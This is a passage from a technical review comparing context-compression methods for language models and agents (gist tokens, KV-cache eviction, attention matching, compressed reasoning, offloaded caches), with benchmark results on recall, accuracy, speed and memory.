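Recall at 16× also gets worse as the input gets longer. The average over all 13 tasks falls from 77.0 at 4K tokens to 67.0 at 16K, while the original decoder loses only one point. Changes to the decoder explain at most a few points of this, since the changed decoder still scored 89.1 at 16K with compression switched off.

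### Compared with shrinking the cache

The researchers also applied several cache-compression methods to the original decoder. Three of them are forms of eviction:

- *SnapKV* removes the entries that receive the least attention from a set of queries, separately for each head. It can use the user's question or work without it.
- *Expected Attention* predicts the queries that are likely to come later, using a normal distribution, and removes the entries they would attend to least.
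- *KVzip* has the model repeat the document and removes the entries that get little attention while it does so.

*Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourth method, which replaces the cache with a smaller set of keys and values that gives nearly the same attention outputs. It comes between eviction and the much slower training of cartridges.

Matching the outputs isn't enough, because the decoder will also attend to a question and its own answer. How much of its attention goes to the document depends on the document's attention mass, which for a query q is

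Mass(q) = Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

Each of the document's keys kᵢ contributes exp(q · kᵢ) to the attention mass for a query q (leaving out the usual scaling). If eviction cuts 100 entries to two, most of this mass disappears, and the document has less influence relative to the new text. Zweiger and colleagues therefore add a bias βⱼ to each remaining key cⱼ, so that it contributes exp(q · cⱼ + βⱼ). If one key replaces 50 identical keys, a bias of log 50, or about 3.9, makes it count as much as all of them.

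The method compresses each head in four steps:

1. It collects sample queries, mostly by having the model repeat the document.
2. It selects which of the original keys to keep, either those with the most attention or those that together best reproduce the mass.
3. It calculates the biases that bring the mass closest to the original for the sample queries.
4. It calculates new values that bring the attention outputs closest to the original.

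The last two steps are least-squares problems, which a computer can solve without gradient descent. On multiple-choice questions about long articles and stories, Attention Matching at 50× compression was more accurate than cartridges and about 100 times faster to prepare. Cartridges might have improved with more training, though.

These are the average RULER scores at 8K tokens in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, where the full text scores 93.4:

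| Method | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLM | 92.5 | 88.1 | 72.1 |
| KVzip | 93.3 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Attention Matching, slower version | 91.5 | 87.1 | 70.4 |
| Expected Attention | 83.1 | 65.3 | 46.9 |
| SnapKV, with the question | 76.2 | 60.3 | 39.1 |
| SnapKV, without the question | 31.0 | 19.4 | 14.1 |

At 4× and 8×, KVzip scores slightly higher than the LCLMs, and it has the same advantage at 4K and 16K tokens. The LCLM leads only at 16×, and even there KVzip recalls a single identifier far better, at 95.8% compared with 61.8%. Entries that survive eviction keep their original keys and values, so the model can copy a string from them in the usual way. But at 16× KVzip has to discard 15 of every 16 entries. When a keyword has several numbers, it finds only 31.3% of them, compared with 71.6% for the LCLM, and it scores 8.2 on identifying the ten most common words, compared with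 52.4.

Attention Matching does much worse at 16K tokens, averaging 82.0 even at 4× compression. The drop is largest on the easiest test, finding a single number in repetitive filler, where its score falls from 99.6 at 8K to 54.4. It still scores 94.0 on a harder test with other needles in the filler. This looks more like a numerical problem with repetitive text than a lack of space, since the researchers report that the method's equation solver became unstable at much greater lengths.

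The LCLMs have their clearest advantage on short, detailed texts. With the whole prompt compressed 16×, the LCLM solves 81.3% of GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 93.3% for the original decoder. Attention Matching solves about 31% and the eviction methods almost none. On longer, more ordinary texts, some of these methods do better than the LCLM. On questions about patient records at 16× compression, the LCLM scores 66.3, Attention Matching 72.8, and SnapKV, which is given the question in advance, 76.3. The score with the full text is 76.8.

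### Speed and memory

With all the cache methods, the decoder has to read the whole document and build the full cache before anything can be removed or replaced, so compressing 16× takes about as long as compressing 4×. KVzip also runs the document through the model again. With an LCLM, the small compressor reads the document and the large decoder reads only the gist tokens, so a higher ratio saves more time.

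Using a smaller model is a poor substitute for compression in this comparison. With 64K tokens of input, the 16× LCLM can start writing after 0.21 seconds on one H200 GPU. Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, takes 0.81 seconds to read the same text uncompressed and scores only 22.5 on the questions about patient records.

The 16× LCLM needs 9 GB of GPU memory for 4K tokens, 23 GB for 512K and 37 GB for a million. With 4× compression, a million tokens take 121 GB. At 512K tokens, the eviction methods exceed the GPU's 141 GB, and Attention Matching fails because of its solver.

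KVzip's memory savings are also partly theoretical. It removes different numbers of entries from different heads, but most software for running models is built for heads that all have the same number. Existing implementations therefore hide the removed entries instead of freeing their memory. An LCLM's gist tokens form a shorter but otherwise ordinary input, so they work with standard software.

The memory tests measure whether a text fits, not whether the model can recall its contents. The RULER scores only go up to 16K tokens, and the LongBench and patient-record scores only go up to 64K, so recall from a million compressed tokens is unknown.

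### Asking for the original text

An LCLM can avoid some recall errors if the original text is still available. To do this, the system divides the document into chunks of 1,024 tokens and gives each an identifier. The model reads all the chunks in compressed form. It can then call a tool named expand with a chunk's identifier to add that chunk's original text to the context. After that, it can expand more chunks or give its answer.

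At 16× compression, this brings the needle tests almost back to the level of the full text. The scores are averages over the eight needle tasks. Those with and without the tool use 50 questions per task, and the full-text scores come from the larger main test:

| Context | 16×, no tool | 16×, with the tool | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 80.9 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| 8K | 75.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| 16K | 69.6 | 95.1 | 99.0 |

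The hardest task improves most. With one identifier among many others in a 16K context, the score rises from 26 to 86.

This shows that the model can use the tool, but not that it can pick out the chunks it needs. The model could make up to 32 calls for a 16K context, which has only 16 chunks, and up to 16 calls for shorter contexts, which have four or eight. It could therefore have reread the entire document in every case, and the paper doesn't report how many chunks it opened.

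The savings depend on the model choosing well which chunks to open. In a 16K context, the gist tokens take up 1,024 positions. Opening one chunk adds another 1,024, which cuts the overall compression from 16× to 8×. After four chunks it is 3.2×, and after all 16 the context is longer than the original. In a context of a million tokens, which becomes 62,500 gist tokens, opening ten chunks still leaves compression of almost 14×. The tool therefore makes most sense for long texts, but the model can't open everything in them, and the tests haven't shown how well it chooses there.

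The researchers present the tool as an alternative to keyword search, which fails when the right words aren't known in advance. In their example, the code that causes a bug in a dashboard's login mentions neither "dashboard" nor "login". A model that has skimmed all the code might still guess the right file. The needle tests don't measure this ability, because the question contains the keyword that appears next to the answer, so a keyword search would find it too.

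Keeping the original text takes little storage, since a million tokens of English are about 4 MB and can stay on disk. The bigger drawback is the delay, because the model has to stop, write a request and read another 1,024 tokens for each chunk. The system also has to store the document for as long as anyone may ask about it, so the gist tokens can't fully replace it.

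## Compressing an agent's history and a model's own reasoning

An agent is a language model that does a task in many steps by calling tools, for example to search the web, run a command or edit a file. Each call and its result go into the context, along with any reasoning the model writes in between, so the context keeps growing as the agent works, unlike a document of fixed length. *KVMem* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coding agent can use up a 200,000-token context just by rereading files and collecting logs.

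The usual solution is for the model to write a summary of the work so far, which replaces the old text in the context. The agent then continues from the summary. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI both do this with the command /compact.

The model has to write the summary before it knows which details later steps will need. Suppose two histories differ only in the port number of a test server, and the summary leaves the number out. Both histories then have the same summary, so no model can tell from it which port to use. Chai and colleagues make this argument about summaries, but it applies to any compression that loses information, including gist tokens.

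Waiting before compressing can help. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents*, cut the cache for each step of a research agent's work to a fifth of its size. To decide what to keep, they first used the queries that the model produced while repeating the step. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 46.0% to 32.8% with eviction and to 31.3% with Attention Matching. When they waited one more step and used the queries from that step instead, accuracy was 44.0% and 39.8%. (Eviction guided by the queries at the end-of-turn marker reached 45.3% without waiting, but waiting worked better in their three other comparisons.)

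### Adding gist tokens to a summary

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REMORY*, keep the written summary and put gist tokens after it. A separate network reads the history H and the new summary S, and writes the gist tokens M:

M = C(H; S), with at most 4,096 gist tokens

The network writes 64 gist tokens for every 1,024 tokens of history and compresses them further if the total would exceed 4,096. A full context of 262,144 tokens would therefore be compressed 64×. At the next compaction, H includes the old summary and the old gist tokens, so a detail can survive several rounds, but the network has to compress it again each time.

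Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns reconstruction, as in ICAE. In the second, the same frozen model predicts an agent's next response twice, once from the full history and once from the summary and gist tokens. The loss compares the two predictions at each token j of the response:

L = Σ wⱼ KL(qⱼ ‖ pⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

Here p is the prediction from the full history, q is the prediction from the compressed history, and the weights wⱼ are slightly larger at the start of the response. This is context distillation with the two sides of the divergence swapped, which penalizes confident invention more heavily. Suppose the digit 7 has probability 0.999 and the digit 9 has probability 0.001 under p, while each has probability 0.5 under q. The usual divergence is 0.69 nats, and the swapped one is 2.76.

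The network takes the summary as input so that it doesn't have to store the same information again. If the summary includes a failed test, gist tokens that repeat this reduce the loss less than gist tokens that help the model predict which file it will open next. Xia and colleagues call this residual memory because it holds information missing from the summary. They don't test a network without the summary as input, so it isn't clear how much the summary helps.

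### Main points and their sources

SummHay is a test in which the model has to report the main points relevant to a query from a large collection of documents and cite the documents each point came from. *Coverage* measures how many of the 621 reference points the answer includes. *Citation F1* measures how accurate the citations are for the points it covers, and the joint score combines the two. Xia and colleagues ran all 92 queries with Qwen3.8-27B:

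| Context | Average input positions | Coverage | Citation F1 | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 96,872 | 72.5 | 56.6 | 43.4 |
| Summary | 1,393 | 67.6 | 57.0 | 39.8 |
| Summary and extra text | same limit as gist tokens | 67.5 | 56.9 | 39.8 |
| Summary and gist tokens | 5,024 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 43.4 |

The gist tokens raised citation F1 by 4.0 points but coverage by only 0.4. They restored the joint score to the full-text level using 5.2% of the input positions. Using the same number of positions for more text didn't help, so the gain didn't come just from having more positions.

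In this benchmark, the gist tokens improved precise reference but barely affected general content. They helped the model connect the points it reported to the right documents, but they didn't recover the main points that the summary had lost. Measuring only coverage would therefore miss almost all of their benefit.

It's less clear that the gist tokens restored lost information about sources. The summary alone already had about the same citation F1 as the full text, and the gist tokens raised it above that level. The model may use 5,000 positions more effectively than 97,000. The full-text score also covers a different set of points, some of which may be harder to attribute. To avoid this problem when comparing the summaries with and without gist tokens, Xia and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 553 points that both covered. Citation F1 still rose from 57.3 to 61.4.

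The documents came from only ten collections, and the 95% interval for the gain in the joint score runs from 0.7 to 6.2 points. Citing a document is also easier than reproducing a serial number.

### Repeated work as a sign of lost information

An agent can make up for lost information by looking it up again, so its final score may not show the loss. Liu and colleagues found this with their compressed caches. Without compression, 11.7% of the agent's search queries nearly repeated an earlier one, compared with 16.7% for one compressed version and 21.3% for another. With the larger Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy barely changed (52.5% without compression, 51.0% and 52.0% with it), but the agent took 28 to 31 steps on average instead of 18.

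REMORY's gist tokens had the opposite effect. Xia and colleagues tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. They counted identical outputs from the same tool within a task, and failed commands or other tool errors:

| Model and test | Score, summary only | Score, with gist tokens | Change in repeated outputs | Change in tool errors |
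|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, BrowseComp | 74.0 | 77.0 | −29.8% | −49.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Terminal-Bench | 71.9 | 76.4 | −17.9% | −39.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, BrowseComp | 84.9 | 89.0 | −29.8% | −27.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Terminal-Bench | 84.3 | 87.6 | −28.1% | −25.3% |

These are totals, so an agent that does less will also repeat less. For Qwen on Terminal-Bench, the cost of the text the model read and wrote fell by a third, more than repeats did, so the agent may have repeated itself less only because it did less. In the other three cases, repeats and errors fell by much more than the cost.

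Each score comes from a single run, and Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the gains there amount to four more solved tasks for Qwen and three for GLM. The evidence is stronger on AutomationBench, a set of 600 business workflows that Qwen ran five times. Qwen's average score rose from 35.5 to 45.3, with a standard deviation of about one point.

Xia and colleagues also stopped 100 of Qwen's BrowseComp runs at various compactions and compared the next action with and without gist tokens, using the same summary. A judge model rated the action with gist tokens better in 70.7% of 488 pairs and the action without them better in 25.0%. This comparison ties the difference to the gist tokens more directly than the full runs do, but the researchers didn't carry out the actions to see which worked better.

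Agents with and without gist tokens could also look up the exact history in an archive. In one task, an agent had deleted helper functions before a compaction, and the summary included the error and the backup file but not the exact edits. The agent reread both files and restored the functions. The gist tokens may have helped it decide what to do, but the exact code came from the files.

### Compressing reasoning as the model writes it

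Much of a long context can be the model's own reasoning, and *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* applies its 16× compressor to this text too. Once the model has written 768 tokens, the compressor replaces the oldest 512 with 32 gist tokens. The question and the latest 256 tokens stay uncompressed. The process repeats after every further 512 tokens.

On all 5,000 problems in the MATH test set, accuracy was 90.52% with this method and 92.46% without it. The method made the cache 3.1 times shorter on average. The longest uncompressed solutions reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, while no compressed context went above 4,135 tokens.

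The paper calls this nearly lossless, but the model got about a quarter more problems wrong (474 instead of 377). The average also includes any solutions too short to trigger compression, so the loss on long solutions could be larger. Still, the same compressor lost far more on the easier GSM8K problems, where it also had to compress the question and lost 12 points.

### Pause tokens

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ABRIDGEKV*, train a model to compress its reasoning without a separate compressor. After each block of 512 tokens, the model reads a set of gist tokens, called pause tokens in the paper, which can attend to the whole block, the question and the earlier gist tokens. The model saves the gist tokens' keys and values and deletes those of the block, but it never compresses the question. Training uses only the ordinary next-token loss.

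The first of three design choices that matter is how the gist tokens' positions are numbered. The model processes the gist tokens after the block, so they can attend to all of it, but their position numbers are spread through the block. This keeps them about as far from later tokens as the text they replaced. Giving them positions after the block instead lowered accuracy from 41.5% to 35.3%.

The second is how many gist tokens each layer keeps. Cai and colleagues halved the number in one layer at a time and measured how much the loss rose. They then trained a new model that keeps 256 gist tokens per block in the six most sensitive layers, 64 in the twelve least sensitive and 128 in the other eighteen. Accuracy rose from 41.5% to 43.0%, although the average was still 128 and the compression ratio 4×.

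The third is block size. With larger blocks, more of the recent text stays exact, and a token late in the solution depends on fewer separate compressions. LightThinker, an earlier method, compresses about 53 tokens at a time, which adds up to about 249 compressions by the end of an average solution, compared with 26 for blocks of 512 tokens.

They tested versions of Qwen3-4B on 446 competition problems, with eight attempts at each:

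| Method | Accuracy | Cache entries kept per 512 tokens | Attempts that hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 43.8% | 512 | 3.4% |
| AbridgeKV | 43.0% | 128 | 3.2% |
| LightThinker, retrained on the same data | 33.3% | 97 | 5.4% |
| R-KV, an eviction method | 42.6% | 144 | 31.7% |

The accuracy gap between AbridgeKV and full attention is small enough to be chance. AbridgeKV finished a problem 3.2 times faster on a busy GPU, and its cache was 3.5 times smaller, including the question and the current block. R-KV was nearly as accurate but wrote 40% more tokens, which cancelled out the time savings. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model recomputes results that eviction has removed.

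They also tested precise recall by inserting a sentence such as "Denote this intermediate result as Q₇ = 7391" into the model's own solutions and then, one to eight compressions later, asking for the number. The compressed model recalled it in 73% of cases and the full-attention model in 98%. Even at 4× compression, a model that nearly matches full attention on competition problems can fail to recall about a quarter of arbitrary four-digit numbers.

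Recall didn't get worse between one and eight compressions. When recall failed, the model attended to the right block's gist tokens as strongly as when it succeeded. Cai and colleagues conclude that recall is limited by what the gist tokens hold, not by whether the model finds them. The attention results make a failed search unlikely, but they don't show whether the gist tokens lack the digits or contain them in a form the model can't read.

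### Why reasoning may be easier to compress

Neither of these papers tests directly why compressing reasoning costs so little accuracy, so the explanations here are inferences from their results.

Most obviously, the question stays uncompressed. The numbers in a mathematics problem are arbitrary, and a model that loses one can't recover it. Most later results are derived from those numbers, so the model can often rederive a result it loses. With AbridgeKV, the model can't be doing this very often, because its solutions were hardly longer than those of the full-attention model (13,257 tokens on average compared with 13,162).

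Reasoning is also easy to predict. The full-attention model's loss was 0.416 nats (0.6 bits) per token on the solutions that Cai and colleagues held back from training. In Ge and colleagues' test, Llama-7B's loss on ordinary text was about 3.2 bits per token. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it suggests that gist tokens need to supply much less information for a block of reasoning than for a page of a document. Kuratov and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty about a text determines how much of it a vector can hold.

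One of AbridgeKV's tests fits this explanation. When a solution reused a number from the previous block, the model gave the number's later digits an average probability of 0.99. Without that block's gist tokens, the probability was still about 0.69, so the model could often infer the digits from what remained. It can't infer inserted random numbers this way, and it recalled none of them without the gist tokens.

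A solution may also contain failed attempts and checks that the model never needs again, and the tests score only the final answer. By contrast, questions in a document test such as RULER can be about any detail in the text.

Training also matters, and both models had been trained to continue from compressed reasoning. *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shortening an agent's context can lower its performance early in training, but that with enough training the agent can match or even outperform one with the full context. That method evicts cache entries instead of writing gist tokens, so it shows that models can adapt to a shortened context, but not that gist tokens are the best way to shorten it.

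### Keeping the full cache outside the GPU

KVMem instead keeps the whole history uncompressed. It moves the old keys and values from the GPU to ordinary memory and then to disk, and brings back the parts that seem relevant to the current step.

The system divides the history into blocks of 32 tokens and keeps a small index with the average key of each block, for every layer and set of keys and values. At each step, it compares the current queries with these averages:

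score(b) = softmax over all blocks of (q · k̄_b / √d)

Here k̄_b is the average key of block b. KVMem adds these scores over the tokens of the current input, averages them over layers and heads, and loads the blocks with the highest totals. The average keys lose detail, but KVMem uses them only to search for blocks. Once it loads a block, the model can read the original keys and values of every token in it.

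It makes this selection once per step because the model's attention to its history changes little within a step. In eight runs of a coding agent, the attention patterns of neighbouring stretches of text diverged by an average of 0.07 bits within a step and 2.59 bits across a boundary between steps.

Chai and colleagues compared methods on LongMemEval-S, which asks questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens, and on agent histories of a million tokens. Every method except the full text had the same limit on how much the model could read at once:

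| Method | Chat histories | Delay before answering | Agent histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 86.6% | 0.3 s | too long |
| Most recent text only | 26.8% | 0.2 s | 20% |
| Summary | 45.6% | 18.9 s | 32% |
| Summary and retrieved text | 86.2% | 26.6 s | 42% |
| KVMem | 85.6% | 0.5 s | 50% |

On the chat histories, a summary alone lost nearly half of the full text's score, and retrieving parts of the original recovered almost all of that loss. Retrieving text worked as well as retrieving keys and values, so accuracy depended on having the original in some form. KVMem's advantage there is speed, because the model doesn't have to reread the retrieved text. Most of the delay for the two summary methods comes from writing the summary, but even excluding that time, retrieving text took 10.6 seconds.

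The test closest to real work used DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks. In 64 runs per method across 16 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 31 times (48.4%) with KVMem and 28 times (43.8%) with Claude Code's automatic summaries, a difference that could easily be chance. It solved 15 of the 16 tasks at least once with KVMem and 13 with summaries. KVMem also cut the time spent reading input from 212 to 95 seconds per task.

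None of these comparisons includes gist tokens, so they don't show whether KVMem would do better than REMORY.

KVMem uses 34 GiB of disk space to store a million tokens, about 9,000 times as much as the same history would take as plain text. The search can also miss a block that the model needs. Because the system has to manage the model's cache directly, developers can't add it to a model they can reach only through a company's API.
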